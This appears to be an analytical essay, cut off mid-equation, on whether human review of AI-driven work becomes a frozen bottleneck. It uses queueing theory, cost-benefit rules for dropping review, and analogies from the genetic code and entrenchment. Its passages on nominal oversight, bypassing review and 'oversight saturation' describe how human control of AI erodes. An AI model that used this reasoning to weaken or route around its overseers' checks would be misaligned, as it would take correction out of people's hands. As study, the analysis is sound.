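# Whether human oversight becomes a frozen bottleneck as AI-driven institutions adapt

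## What would it mean for human oversight to become a frozen bottleneck?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means keeping people in a position to monitor, check, override or stop automated systems. Governments and companies rely on it as a main safeguard. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk systems, and corporate guidelines commonly call for a qualified person to check an AI system's output before it takes effect. Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow* that all such rules assume reviewers have the capacity to examine everything they approve, whatever the volume.

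That assumption weakens as AI systems take over the work before and after human review. The steps that still require a person then take up a growing share of the total time. An institution can leave such a step as it is and accept the delay, and the step may then become a frozen bottleneck. It can also keep the step in name only, abolish it, or move people elsewhere in the process.

Software development at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is one example. Engineers there, often with an AI coding agent writing much of the code, submit each change as a pull request, which someone must read and approve before the change goes into the product. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), code output per engineer tripled within a year and review became a bottleneck, with many pull requests skimmed rather than read properly. The company then assigned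 teams of AI agents to review nearly every pull request. The agents look for bugs in parallel, discard false alarms and rank the remaining bugs, which takes about 20 minutes on average. The share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. A person still has to approve each pull request.

These figures come from the seller of the tool, and a comment does not necessarily prevent a fault, but some of the comments clearly mattered. In one case the agents flagged a routine-looking one-line change that would have broken the login system of a live service, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it. It remains uncertain how much the human approver now contributes. Someone who reads the agents' findings and clicks "approve" may be exercising judgment or merely passing the findings along, and Anthropic does not report how often approvers depart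 from them. Boonstra (2026), in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, describes the same shift at Google's Office of the CTO, where the slowest part of shipping software moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it.

### Decision points, influence and frozen parts

A human decision point is a step where a process cannot continue until a person has approved, refused or chosen, such as the approval of a pull request. Its influence is how much the outcome would change if the person decided differently. The step can lose its influence while remaining in place. A manager may overrule every refusal, or the reviewer may approve every case without reading it, so that nothing in a case would ever lead to a refusal even though the reviewer still has the power to refuse. A rough test for both situations is to replace the reviewer with a rule that approves everything and count how many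 outcomes change. The test misses deterrence, because engineers who expect a careful reviewer may submit better work, and that effect would fade only some time after the reviewer had gone.

A bottleneck is the step whose capacity limits the output of the whole process. A frozen component is a part that stays nearly unchanged while the parts around it change, because altering it would disrupt many others. A step can be either without being the other. A lender with too few reviewers can hire more, so its bottleneck is not frozen. A bank may keep the same account-number format for decades because all its programs read it, but the format doesn't slow anything down. Human approval becomes a frozen bottleneck when it limits output and is also hard to redesign because so many laws, contracts, audit procedures and job descriptions assume it.

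The phrase "human oversight" covers two different powers. Drawing on a review of how management scholars and AI researchers use the terms, *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight. Control operates before or during an action to prevent failure, as with a programmed limit, a shutdown procedure, or a person whose consent the system needs before it acts. Oversight belongs to policy and management, or comes after the event, as with audits, accident reports, appeals and liability. It detects failures, repairs them, or gives someone a reason to avoid the next one. An auditor who finds in March that a bank wrongly refused a loan in January can order a correction but could not have stopped the refusal. Oversight meant to prevent harm therefore also needs some form of control.

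By these definitions, a human decision point is a form of control, even where the law calls it oversight. Common usage is looser. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) use "human oversight" for everything from monitoring to overriding, much as the AI Act does. Distinguishing control from oversight is useful because they fail differently. Human control fails when harm occurs before a person can understand the situation and react. For example, nobody could supervise a car's fuel injection pulse by pulse. Oversight after the fact fails when nobody detects the error or nobody can undo it. Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation as a first measure of oversight. If reviewers look at 80% of cases, notice half the errors in them and repair 90% of those, they correct 36% of all errors.

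### How the human step comes to fill the time

Suppose a case takes eight hours of work and one hour of review, and AI then speeds up the work but not the review. Let h be the share of the original time that is human, here 1/9, and let the rest become a times faster. The original time counts as 1. The human part still takes h, the remainder shrinks from 1 − h to (1 − h)/a, and the process as a whole runs faster by a factor of

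1 / (h + (1 − h)/a).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about programs that run on many processors at once.

| Work becomes faster by a factor of | Hours per case | Overall speed-up | Review as share of total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 11% |
| 2 | 5 | 1.8 | 20% |
| 10 | 1.8 | 5 | 56% |
| 100 | 1.08 | 8.3 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 1.008 | 8.9 | 99% |

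As long as the review takes an hour, the overall speed-up stays below 9, however fast the AI becomes. The table also shows why a manager will next look to shorten the review. At a = 100, making the AI another ten times faster raises the overall speed-up from 8.3 to 8.9, while cutting the review to half an hour raises it to 15.5. Before AI sped up the work, saving that half hour would have shortened a nine-hour process by only about 6%, and hardly anyone would have argued over it.

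The formula takes the hour of review as fixed. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, asks what determines it. Liang treats a task as a long series of small decisions, some fraction of which are novel, meaning that the AI system cannot infer what the person wants. The person has to specify those decisions, divide up the task, check the output and correct mistakes. If each of these takes a constant amount of effort per decision, total human effort grows in proportion to the size of the task. A better system lowers the effort per decision. In Liang's simulations with 30% novel decisions, a more capable agent that caught most of its own errors cut this from 0.84 units to 0.36, but a task twice as large still took twice the effort.

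Errors accumulate over many steps, which adds to the need for checking. An agent that gets each step right with probability 0.99 completes 100 steps without a mistake only 36.6% of the time. To keep every stretch of work between checks at least 80% reliable, a person must check the agent every 22 steps. At 0.999 per step, the interval grows to 223 steps. Checks become much rarer, but for any given level of reliability their number still rises with the length of the task.

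Liang acknowledges that the proportionality is largely built into the assumptions, and describes how they could fail. Automated tests and formal proofs can take over much of the checking. One high-level instruction may settle many lower-level decisions. A system that learns during the task would need less guidance as it went on, and a system that pursued its own goals would need no instructions. So the human share h depends on the kind of work, and will fall fastest where a machine can verify the result.

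### What happens in the queue

Cases can pile up even when a reviewer has enough capacity to handle them. Suppose a reviewer can complete 10 cases a day on average, cases arrive at random, and some take longer than others. In the standard model of such a queue, the average time in days from a case's arrival to its completion is 1 divided by the difference between the reviewer's daily capacity and the daily arrival rate. At 5 arrivals a day, the average is 1/(10 − 5) = 0.2 days. Increasing arrivals by 10%, from 9 to 9.9 a day, raises the average from 1 day to 10, with an average of 99 cases on hand. At 10 or more arrivals a day, the average backlog grows without limit. Delays build up below capacity because a reviewer cannot save idle hours from a quiet morning for a busy afternoon, and the closer the workload is to capacity, the fewer quiet hours remain for catching up.

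Faster drafting can lengthen such a queue even when it saves the reviewer time on average. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that either does each task by hand or reviews an AI draft, where some faulty drafts pass review and return later as repair work. In the main example, a task takes one hour by hand and an average of 0.85 hours with AI, usually for a half-hour review but occasionally for a long repair. Waiting time depends on how much task times vary as well as on their average, and the rare long repairs delay every task behind them. With one task arriving every two hours, the calculated average wait is 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI. AI shortens the wait only above about 0.76 tasks an hour, when the manual queue is so close to overload that the saving in average task time outweighs the added variation.

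The same model explains why a crowded queue makes review less thorough. Every minute spent on one draft delays all the others, so a sensible reviewer examines only drafts whose risk of error exceeds a threshold. Bartolucci and Vivo find that this threshold equals the loss from delay divided by the product of the reviewer's effectiveness and the loss from an error that gets through. In one of their calculations, the reviewer passes any draft with less than about an 11% chance of error. When risky drafts become more common, they need more checking, the queue lengthens, delay does more harm, and the threshold rises to about 33%. Even a reviewer who is neither lazy nor biased therefore looks less closely at a given draft when more of the drafts are bad. This result is theoretical, and its numbers are illustrative.

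Naito cites some direct evidence for the effect from research on patent examiners, whose promotions came with fewer hours per application. They searched less, granted more patents, and granted patents of lower average validity. More generally, Naito holds that review is substantive only while the total time the items need stays within the reviewers' available hours. Beyond that point, some items go unread or all of them get less attention. If the load grows by 30% a year and capacity otherwise stays level, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. Limiting submissions slows the growth itself.

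Naito calls the frozen bottleneck an uncalibrated hypothesis and limits it to fields where anyone can submit material, no mechanical test can establish that the material is correct, errors do serious harm, and a person or organisation answers for those errors. Patent offices fit this description. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. A hospital whose fixed staff use AI for diagnosis does not fit, because its workload depends on the number of patients, which does not rise when text becomes easier to produce.

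### When removing the review pays

An organisation gains by removing a review when the review costs more than the losses it prevents. The loss prevented per case equals the error rate times the catch rate (the share of errors that the reviewer notices and stops) times the loss from one error that gets through. Suppose an AI system gets 1 loan file in 1,000 wrong, each error that gets through costs the lender $20,000, and a review costs $5. A reviewer who catches half the errors prevents 0.001 × 0.5 × $20,000 = $10 of loss per file, twice what the review costs. A reviewer who catches one error in ten prevents only $2, so the lender does better without the review. The review breaks even at a catch rate of 25%.

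*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a study of software that reads financial documents, contains a formal proof of an equivalent rule. Let q be the probability that the machine's output is correct, r the probability that an error remains after review, c the cost of review and L the loss from an error. Review has the lower expected loss exactly when

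q < 1 − r − c/L.

In the loan example, the right-hand side is 0.99925 with the better reviewer and 0.99885 with the worse one. The machine's accuracy of 0.999 lies between them, so the answer depends on the reviewer. The study adds that real reviewers differ in skill, introduce errors and cause delays, all of which a full calculation would have to include.

As AI makes fewer errors, a reviewer prevents less loss per file, even if the reviewer's skill stays the same. If the error rate falls to 1 in 10,000, the reviewer who catches half the errors prevents $1 of loss per file, and a perfect reviewer prevents only $2. Review is worth more when each error does more damage. At $1 million per error and the same error rate, the reviewer who catches half prevents $50 per file. Organisations will therefore probably drop checks on small, frequent decisions first and keep them on large ones. Some engineers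 already reason this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer interviews that Anthropic published, describes Chad Kunsman of the software company Gusto, who lets an automated check handle most of his coding agent's commands but verifies each one by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure. He weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake could be.

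Two features of the rule make removal more likely than the public might want. First, overload lowers the catch rate, so a review can fail the test because it is understaffed and then be abolished for its poor results. Second, an organisation normally counts only its own losses. If a lender wrongly refuses a family a loan, the family may lose a house while the lender loses a fee. The review fails the test if L is only the fee, but might pass easily if L included the family's loss. Liability law and rights of appeal can shift part of that loss onto the lender, and the test then favours keeping the reviewer.

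### Four outcomes

An institution under this pressure can end up in one of four positions.

| Outcome | Does the case wait for a person? | Does the person's decision matter? | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human step stays and sets the pace | Yes | Yes | Backlogs; refusals that take effect |
| It stays as nominal oversight | Yes, if only briefly | Hardly or not at all | Almost universal approval; seconds per case |
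| It is gone | No | No | Cases completed with no approver |
| It moves to another point | Not at the old point | Possibly, at the new one | People write rules, approve plans or audit samples |

People can deliberately choose to remain the bottleneck and set the pace. In his essay *the final bottleneck*, the programmer Armin Ronacher gives the example of Pi, an open-source coding project that automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't already trust and sometimes stops taking contributions for a while. This holds back contributions until the maintainers can handle them. But some work never gets done as a result, which a firm with impatient customers may find hard to accept.

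Oversight is nominal when a human decision point still exists in the rules but has little or no influence. It can be nominal from the start, as in the systems Manheim and Homewood describe, where a person's job is to approve what a computer has already determined, which makes an automated process look like human judgment. More often, it probably becomes nominal gradually. Mitchell and colleagues trace how users of AI agents stop paying attention to what they approve after repeated permission requests, and how long reliance on automation then erodes the skills they would need to notice a fault. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in long before any visible failure. Planting known errors and counting how many the reviewer stops is a better test than the approval rate, which may be high simply because the work is good.

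Oversight is removed through a bypass, a change that allows decisions to be made without passing through the human decision point. An organisation may delete the step from its procedures, or keep it but route most cases around it. Organisations have a reason to remove nominal oversight because, by the rule above, a review that catches nothing uses resources without providing any benefit. A legal requirement can still keep it in place, for example when a statute requires a signature but doesn't specify how carefully the signatory must read.

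When the human step moves, people usually make fewer decisions, each with a wider scope. A credit officer who used to approve loans one by one may now set the criteria that a system applies to ten thousand loans, or inspect a sample at the end of the month. This change can increase or reduce the officer's influence. Some evidence suggests that people use their judgment more at some points than at others. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests to run a single command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Moving from individual approvals to monthly audits also replaces control with oversight, in Manheim and Homewood's sense, which is a loss wherever nobody can reverse the harm afterwards.

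One process can show several of these outcomes at once. A lender might keep a slow and serious review for mortgages, a nominal one for car loans and none for credit cards.

### Variation, heredity and selection

None of these outcomes requires anyone to plan the overall result, which is one reason to look at evolutionary theory. Natural selection has three ingredients: members of a population differ (variation), offspring resemble their parents in the features that differ (heredity), and some variants leave more copies because of those features (selection). Together, these make the variants that leave the most copies common, although no individual aims at that. Lending offices could meet the same description. They differ in how much human review they use, new branches and imitators copy existing procedures, and offices with faster or cheaper procedures may win more customers and open more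 branches. If 1 office in 100 lends without human review and such offices multiply 10% faster each year than the rest, they become the majority after about 48 years. With an advantage of 50% a year, it takes a little over 11 years. If lending without review leads to ruinous losses, these offices multiply more slowly than the rest and the practice dies out.

Two lines of evolutionary research bear on human oversight. Biologists have long studied what freezes a component, or why some parts of organisms hardly change over very long periods while others change freely. They have also studied how units that once lived independently, such as single cells, became parts of larger bodies, and what influence they kept there. The second line of research resembles the gradual disempowerment argument, which holds that people may lose influence over institutions once those institutions no longer need their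 labour.

The comparison has limits. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) applies multilevel selection, the theory that selection can act on individuals and their groups at the same time, to employees, teams, firms and industries. It cautions that this extension requires care because institutions write their rules down explicitly. Unlike a gene, such a rule can be changed deliberately, and a parliament can rewrite it in an afternoon with future effects in mind. Specialists also disagree about AI systems themselves. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry regard AI that can evolve as a distinct class of risk. They contrast "breeder" settings, where people control the process, with open "ecosystem" settings, a distinction that Rana and Singh find particularly useful in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026). Boudry accepts that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous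 but thinks Müller, Steels and Szathmáry overstate how near it is. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) invokes the precautionary principle, that a lack of full certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This is an argument for acting early, but it doesn't settle how near the danger is.

The most useful biological concept for understanding how human decision points freeze is evolvability, a system's capacity to produce heritable changes that selection can use. The biologists Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart identified several properties that give organisms this capacity, including division into compartments and weak links between regulatory processes. *Rethinking Causation in Cancer with Evolutionary Developmental Biology* explains that each of these properties makes parts less dependent on one another. Likewise, an approval step should be easy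 to speed up, move or abolish if little else depends on it, but may stay unchanged long after people recognize that it causes delays if many other procedures rely on it.

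## Why do some parts of an evolving system stay fixed while the rest changes?

The genetic code, the table of rules by which cells turn genes into proteins, is the best-known frozen component in biology. A gene is a string of four chemical letters, or bases, which the cell reads three at a time. Each group of three, called a codon, either specifies one of 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, or marks the end of the protein. There are 64 possible codons, so most amino acids have more than one. Bacteria, trees and people use almost the same table, although they have otherwise diverged greatly since their last common ancestor.

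### The frozen accident

*The Origin of the Genetic Code* (Crick, 1968) compares two explanations for why the genetic code stays fixed. Either chemistry forces each codon to match its amino acid, or the code is a "frozen accident". In the second account, early organisms could survive changes to the code because they used only a few amino acids and made crude proteins. As their descendants made more proteins, and more refined ones, each codon appeared in more places. A mutation that changed a codon's meaning would then have altered every protein whose gene contained it. Most of those proteins would have worked worse, and the organism would have died unless many other mutations happened to repair the damage at once. The code therefore stopped changing, however its assignments had first arisen.

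Suppose each altered place in a protein has a 1% chance of killing the organism. The organism would survive a change to 10 places about 90% of the time, but a change to 1,000 places only about once in 23,000 times. An ordinary mutation affects one place in one protein, but a change to the genetic code affects many places at once, so proteins can keep evolving while the code stays fixed.

The evidence supports describing the genetic code as "frozen" more than as an "accident". *Frozen Accident Pushing 50* (Koonin, 2017) reviews half a century of attempts to explain the code in other ways. The assignments of codons to amino acids are clearly not random. Similar amino acids tend to have similar codons, so a copying error often does little harm, and fewer than one in a million random codes limit the damage as well. But there are more than 10^84 possible codes, and billions of them would do better.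 In Koonin's account, a lineage could reach a better code only by passing through generations of badly functioning organisms, which natural selection would eliminate even if their descendants would benefit.

Koonin describes a second force that keeps the genetic code fixed. Microbes often take up genes from other species, and a microbe with its own code would misread them. Vetsigian, Woese and Goldenfeld ran simulations that began with many random codes. Only a few codes survived when organisms could exchange genes, but the codes became more diverse when organisms could not. A part can therefore stay fixed because other systems rely on it, even if the system it belongs to could handle the change internally.

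### Where the code has changed

If dependence freezes the genetic code, the code should change most easily where few proteins rely on it. *Genetic Code Evolution Reveals the Neutral Emergence of Mutational Robustness* (Massey, 2015) reports this pattern in bacteria. All the bacteria then known to have a codon with a changed meaning had unusually few proteins. Most of them live inside animal or plant cells, where the host provides much of what they need, and they have lost the genes they no longer use. One insect-dwelling species has a genome of 112,000 base pairs, compared with about 4 million for the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*.

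Changes to the genetic code are rare and small. *gTranslate* (Chaumeil, Hugenholtz and Parks, 2026) classifies 99.5% of 356,020 genomes from bacteria and similar microbes as using the standard bacterial code. In the rest, one of the three stop codons codes for an amino acid. Koonin cites a survey of 23 variant codes across all forms of life, each with no more than two reassigned codons. The most common change makes a stop codon code for tryptophan, the rarest amino acid. Few places in a genome depend on a stop codon, because each gene has only one, at its end.

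Biologists have proposed two ways for a codon to change its meaning without killing the organism. It may first disappear from the genome, so that nothing depends on it when it returns with a new meaning. Massey doubts that this happens often, because some reassigned codons are of a type that should be especially common in those genomes. Alternatively, the cell may read the codon both ways for a period. Some *Candida* yeasts still read one codon sometimes as leucine and sometimes as serine. This ambiguity does less harm in an organism with fewer proteins.

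Ciliates, a group of single-celled organisms, are a conspicuous exception to the pattern. *Multiple independent genetic code reassignments of the UAG stop codon* (McGowan, Richards and colleagues, 2024) reports that they have the greatest variety of nuclear genetic codes, and Massey acknowledges that their genomes and sets of proteins are not small. The number of dependents evidently explains much of the freezing but not all of it.

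### Rewriting the code on purpose

Engineers can make changes that natural selection blocks, because they can plan many changes together and accept a temporary loss of fitness. In 2025 a team in Cambridge, England, completed Syn57, a living strain of *E. coli* that uses 57 codons instead of 64. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *Syn57 represents a new chapter in the genetic code of life* reports that the team eliminated four serine codons, two alanine codons and one stop codon. This took more than 101,000 replacements. The researchers built the genome in 38 fragments, tested how bacteria grew with each one, repaired the faulty stretches and joined the fragments step by step.

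The team replaced each unwanted codon with another for the same amino acid, which in principle left every protein unchanged. A laboratory can safely give a codon a new meaning only after nothing in the genome uses it, so the team left that step for later.

The strain grows more slowly as a result. It takes four hours to double its numbers, while ordinary *E. coli* takes about one, according to Zimmer (2025) in the *New York Times*. Nyerges, Chiappino-Pepe and colleagues (2024) write in *Synthetic genomes unveil the effects of synonymous recoding* that earlier recoded strains also grew more slowly.

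| Change to *E. coli* | Codons replaced | Effect on doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Rare arginine codons in essential genes | 123 | 28% longer |
| One stop codon, everywhere | 321 | 60% longer |
| Syn61 (three codons removed) | More than 18,000 | 73% to 153% longer |
| Syn57 (seven codons removed) | More than 101,000 | About four times as long |

The comparison is rough because the experiments differ in other ways, but the harm clearly does not rise in proportion to the number of edits. Much of it comes from dependencies that the code table does not list. Genes can overlap, so a swap that is harmless in one can damage the other. Nyerges and colleagues, working on a different 57-codon design, found that swaps can also change how the gene's RNA copy folds, or create a false starting signal that makes the cell copy stretches it shouldn't. Their design needed 62,007 codon swaps and 11,108 further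 edits, and by 2024 they had it working in seven sections, each in a separate strain. They had earlier estimated that there was roughly one lethal fault per 50,000 base pairs.

AI may make this kind of repair easier. Scientific American's *Scientists used AI to rewrite part of life's alphabet* describes an attempt to remove the amino acid isoleucine from the ribosome, the cell's protein-making machine. Replacing it with similar amino acids in 39 important genes cut the bacteria's fitness to about 40% of normal. AI models then proposed subtler redesigns, which passed tests individually but killed the cells when combined. After the team traced the conflict, the bacteria kept over 90% of normal fitness with isoleucine removed from 21 of the 52 ribosomal proteins. More than 81,000 isoleucines remain elsewhere in the genome.

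Robertson, one of the leaders of the Syn57 project, told Zimmer that Syn57's survival led him to favour Crick's theory, since it shows there is "nothing fundamental" about the universal code. Syn57 does show that life can manage without the full codon table. It also shows that a part becomes fixed because so much relies on it, and that someone who can find and rewrite whatever depends on it can make it changeable again, though with drawbacks.

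### Entrenchment

The philosopher William Wimsatt developed a general account of this process, which he calls generative entrenchment. *Generative Entrenchment, Modularity and Evolvability* (Wimsatt and Schank, 2004) represents an organism as a network in which an arrow from one part to another means that the first affects the second. A part's entrenchment is how much of the network it affects, either directly or through other parts. If A directly affects only B, but B affects fifty other parts, A is deeply entrenched.

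In the simplest models, the chance that changing a part will be an improvement falls exponentially with the number of parts that depend on it, for the same reason as in the codon arithmetic. Parts that act early in an organism's development usually have more parts depending on them, so they should change less over evolution than parts that act late.

Wimsatt and Schank tested the idea against a model by the biologist Stuart Kauffman. In Kauffman's simulations, 100 small gene networks with 20 connections each went through 1,000 generations of mutation and selection. Every lost connection reduced fitness by the same amount, and about 45% of the good connections disappeared at random. Wimsatt and Schank instead made the reduction larger when more of the network lay downstream of the lost connection. A similar share of connections disappeared, but nearly all of them had little depending on them.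 Even small differences in these reductions were enough to protect the entrenched connections.

Some organisms, including amphibians and sea urchins, vary a good deal in their earliest stages of development, where the simple models predict the least change. Wimsatt and Schank suspect that duplication and modularity explain some of these exceptions. If an organism has two copies of a part, one can change while the other keeps working. If it has separate modules, a change in one has few effects on the rest.

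Entrenchment can preserve a part that performs badly. The closest natural parallel to a frozen bottleneck is in photosynthesis. Plants capture carbon dioxide with an enzyme called RuBisCO, which evolved when the air contained almost no oxygen. In modern air it often reacts with oxygen instead, which wastes energy. Another photosynthetic protein, D1, is damaged by bright light. Leister (2019), in *Thawing out frozen metabolic accidents*, cites an estimate that these two faults together reduce the potential efficiency of photosynthesis by at least half. Hundreds of millions of years of selection have not removed them, because the proteins fit so closely with their neighbours that changing one disrupts the others. When researchers gave cyanobacteria single core proteins from flowering plants, which shared 78% to 86% of their amino acids with the cyanobacterial versions, the resulting strains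 photosynthesised badly or could not live by photosynthesis at all. Leister concludes that engineers will often have to replace a whole module at once.

Wimsatt (2006), in *Generative entrenchment and an evolutionary developmental biology for culture*, extended the argument to culture, where people build new skills on ones they learned earlier. Arithmetic is entrenched in this sense because accounting, engineering and statistics all depend on it.

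### Fixed cores and loose connections

Fixed parts can be obstacles, but Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart argue that some also make the rest of an organism easier to change. Their theory, called facilitated variation, addresses the old puzzle of how random mutations could produce complicated new structures that work.

Their answer is that mutations rarely have to build anything complicated. Animals share core processes that have changed little for hundreds of millions of years, such as how cells make proteins, move, divide and signal to one another. Evolution mostly changes when, where and how strongly these processes operate. For example, blood vessels grow towards tissue that is short of oxygen, so if a mutation lengthens a leg, the vessels extend into it without a further mutation.

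This works because of weak linkage, meaning that the signal that starts a process contains little information about how to carry it out. A light switch is weakly linked to a lamp. It only closes a circuit, so the owner can replace the bulb with a different kind without changing the switch. With weak linkage, a small mutation can connect an old process to a new signal.

In cilia, the tiny antennae on many animal cells, receptors for light, smells and growth factors all feed into a shared set of molecules that can trigger many different responses (Ott and Lippincott-Schwartz, 2025, *Design principles of ciliary signaling*). Because new receptors can use this existing machinery, cilia have evolved many roles. But the shared machinery is also what engineers call a fragile point, since a rare mutation that damages it can cause disease in the kidneys, eyes, liver and heart at once.

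Biologists call this arrangement, with many inputs, a narrow core and many outputs, a bow-tie network. Another example is metabolism, where cells break down a wide range of nutrients into 12 basic molecules, from which they build everything else. *Evolution of Bow-Tie Architectures in Biology* (Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues, 2015) also gives an example from human technology. Coal, sunlight and oil all feed a grid that delivers one standard form of electricity that any appliance can use. Power companies can replace a coal plant with solar panels, and households can buy new appliances, without consulting each other, but changing the voltage would affect all of them.

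### When a narrow core evolves

A narrow core is possible only if the outputs do not need much separate information. Suppose a network receives three quantities, x, y and z, and has to produce three outputs:

- x + 2y + z
- 2x + 4y + 2z
- 3x + 6y + 3z

Each output is a multiple of the first, so a single component in the middle could calculate x + 2y + z and pass it on. If the third output were x + y instead, the middle would need two components. Mathematicians call the number of independent outputs the rank of the task. The rank is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second, and the middle always needs at least as many components as the rank.

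Friedlander and colleagues simulated populations of layered networks that evolved to perform such tasks. In one set of runs, each network had five layers of six components, and the tasks ranged from rank 1 to rank 6. A narrow core evolved reliably only when the task's rank was lower than the number of inputs and outputs, and mutations multiplied the strength of a connection by a random number instead of adding a random number to it. Multiplication leaves a connection near zero almost unchanged, so useless connections fade and stay weak, while addition keeps strengthening them again. When both conditions held, the width of the core equaled the rank of the task. No bow-tie appeared with full-rank tasks, even though the networks learned to perform them.

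Itoh, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the evolution of bow-tie architecture in signaling networks*, repeated these simulations with different starting points and found that a narrow core also appeared with a full-rank task whenever all the connections started out very weak. Multiplicative mutations change strong connections by larger amounts, so a path that is slightly stronger early on can come to carry most of the signal before the others have developed. The middle layers later widened again to six components when the task had full rank, but stayed narrow when it was simpler. Networks that began with strong connections usually kept a wide middle, even when the task would have allowed a narrow one.

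Together, the two sets of simulations indicate that a core can form as a side effect of growth from weak beginnings, and that it lasts if the task can be compressed. A small firm where every decision goes through the founder may have developed that way for a similar reason, without anyone having compared alternatives. By the same logic, the arrangement should last only while the same few decisions by the founder can meet the firm's various needs. However, both sets of simulations use very simple networks, and neither tested organisations.

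### Indispensable without ever having been useful

Removing a part can cause a failure even if the part never improved anything. Constructive neutral evolution, a theory that the biologist Arlin Stoltzfus set out in 1999, explains how this can happen. Suppose protein A does its job alone, and protein B happens to stick to it without helping or hurting. A mutation then damages A in a way that would normally be harmful, but B holds A in shape. Because the damage has no effect on the organism, selection does not remove it, and it may spread through the population by chance. A no longer works without B, so the organism has two essential parts instead of one, though it works exactly as well as before.

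Each such step could in principle reverse, but there are usually many more ways to damage A than to restore its independence, so further mutations tend to deepen the dependence. Biologists compare this to a ratchet, and a related ratchet may help keep cells tied to multicellular bodies. A molecular pump in fungi provides direct evidence. It uses two different proteins where its ancestor used one, and when researchers reconstructed the ancestral protein, it could replace both. The fungi gained a part because the two descendant proteins had each lost some of the ancestor's abilities.

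Some evolutionary biologists want this to be the default explanation for complexity, so that anyone who claims a complex feature evolved because it was useful would have to show it. Others start by assuming the feature was useful, which they consider more likely. Either way, showing that an organism needs a part today doesn't prove that the part ever improved the organism.

Human review can become necessary in the same way. For example, clerks at an insurance office might check the addresses on claims before a supervisor approves them. Because the supervisor would notice a wrong address anyway, the clerks might gradually stop checking. The final error rate would be the same as before, but the office could no longer do without the supervisor. Replacing the supervisor with a rule that approves everything, the rough test of influence described earlier, would now have a large effect, but that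 would not show that the review had ever improved on the original process.

The analogy is weaker where review is expensive. A protein that does nothing uses very few of a cell's resources, but a supervisor has to be paid, and a manager may notice the duplication before any dependence develops. Neutral dependence should therefore build up mainly around cheap steps, such as an extra signature or a form that someone quickly initials.

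### What this predicts for a human decision point

These theories support the earlier expectation that a human decision point freezes when many other procedures rely on its output. At one lender, an officer's approval may be a checkbox in a single program, and a manager could delete it in an afternoon. At another, the same approval releases the money, starts the insurance, tells auditors who is responsible and allows the lender to sell the loan to an investor. Removing it there would mean changing four procedures, some of which belong to other organisations. Organisational researchers study a similar inertia in firms. Telephone companies took decades to automate their exchanges, partly because so much else depended on the operators.

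This prediction depends less on how well the officer judges loans than on how many procedures use the answer, so a poor review that many procedures use should outlast a good one that none use. Syn57 also suggests an early sign that a review is being removed. An institution that plans to abolish a review can first change the procedures that use its output, one at a time, while the reviewers keep working as before. By the time it dismisses the reviewers, little may depend on them.

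It also matters whether the other procedures depend on the approval itself or on the person who gives it. An approval resembles the core of a bow-tie network, since it reduces a long loan file to "yes" or "no". If the payment system needs only that word, its link to the human approver is weak, and a machine can supply the word instead. The approval would then stay fixed while the approver could change, just as the grid's voltage stays fixed while its power stations change.

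| What other procedures rely on | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The step is easy to remove |
| A recorded "yes" or "no" from any source | The record stays, but a machine can take over the decision |
| The signature of an accountable person | The person stays, perhaps without influence |
| The person's judgment of the particular case | The person keeps influence until something else can supply the judgment |

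The third row marks the main limit of the comparison with biology, which is that a conserved part need not be influential. Some conserved parts have great influence. Friedlander and colleagues note that certain genes at the narrow point of a developmental network can produce markedly different bodies when their activity changes. Standard electric current is also conserved, and every appliance in a house stops without it, but it does not determine which ones the owner switches on. Similarly, under nominal oversight, no loan goes out without a required signature, but the signature has no effect on who gets one.

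## What keeps the parts of a larger whole influential?

A part of a living thing can be essential without having any influence, just as a loan may still require a signature that no longer affects who gets it. Human red blood cells carry oxygen to every organ, but they have no nucleus and cannot make new proteins, and the body replaces them after about four months. Mitochondria, which release most of the energy a cell uses, have kept more independence. They descend from free-living bacteria, still carry a few genes of their own, and can trigger the death of the whole cell when damaged.

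Whether parts keep any influence depends partly on how selection among them compares with selection among the wholes they belong to.

### Selection inside groups and between them

To see how multilevel selection works, suppose two groups, such as banking chains, each have ten lending offices. A person checks every loan in eight of group A's offices and two of group B's. Offices without this check cost less to run, so their number grows by a factor of 1.2 each round, while the number of offices with it stays the same. Group A as a whole grows by a further factor, m, perhaps because its reputation for careful lending attracts customers to all its offices.

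| Offices with the human check | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| After one round, m = 1.5 | 12 of 15.6 (77%) | 2 of 11.6 (17%) | 14 of 27.2 (51.5%) |
| After one round, m = 1.3 | 10.4 of 13.5 (77%) | 2 of 11.6 (17%) | 12.4 of 25.1 (49.4%) |

The check's share falls within both groups, whatever the value of m. At m = 1.5 its overall share still rises, because group A, where the check is common, now has 57% of all offices. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. At m = 1.3 group A grows too little to offset the losses within the groups, so the overall share falls. The break-even value is about m = 1.36.

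An equation that George Price published in the early 1970s separates the two effects. For groups, it can take this form:

w̄ Δp̄ = Cov(w, p) + E(w Δp)

- p is the share of offices in a group that have the check, and Δp is the change in that share inside the group.
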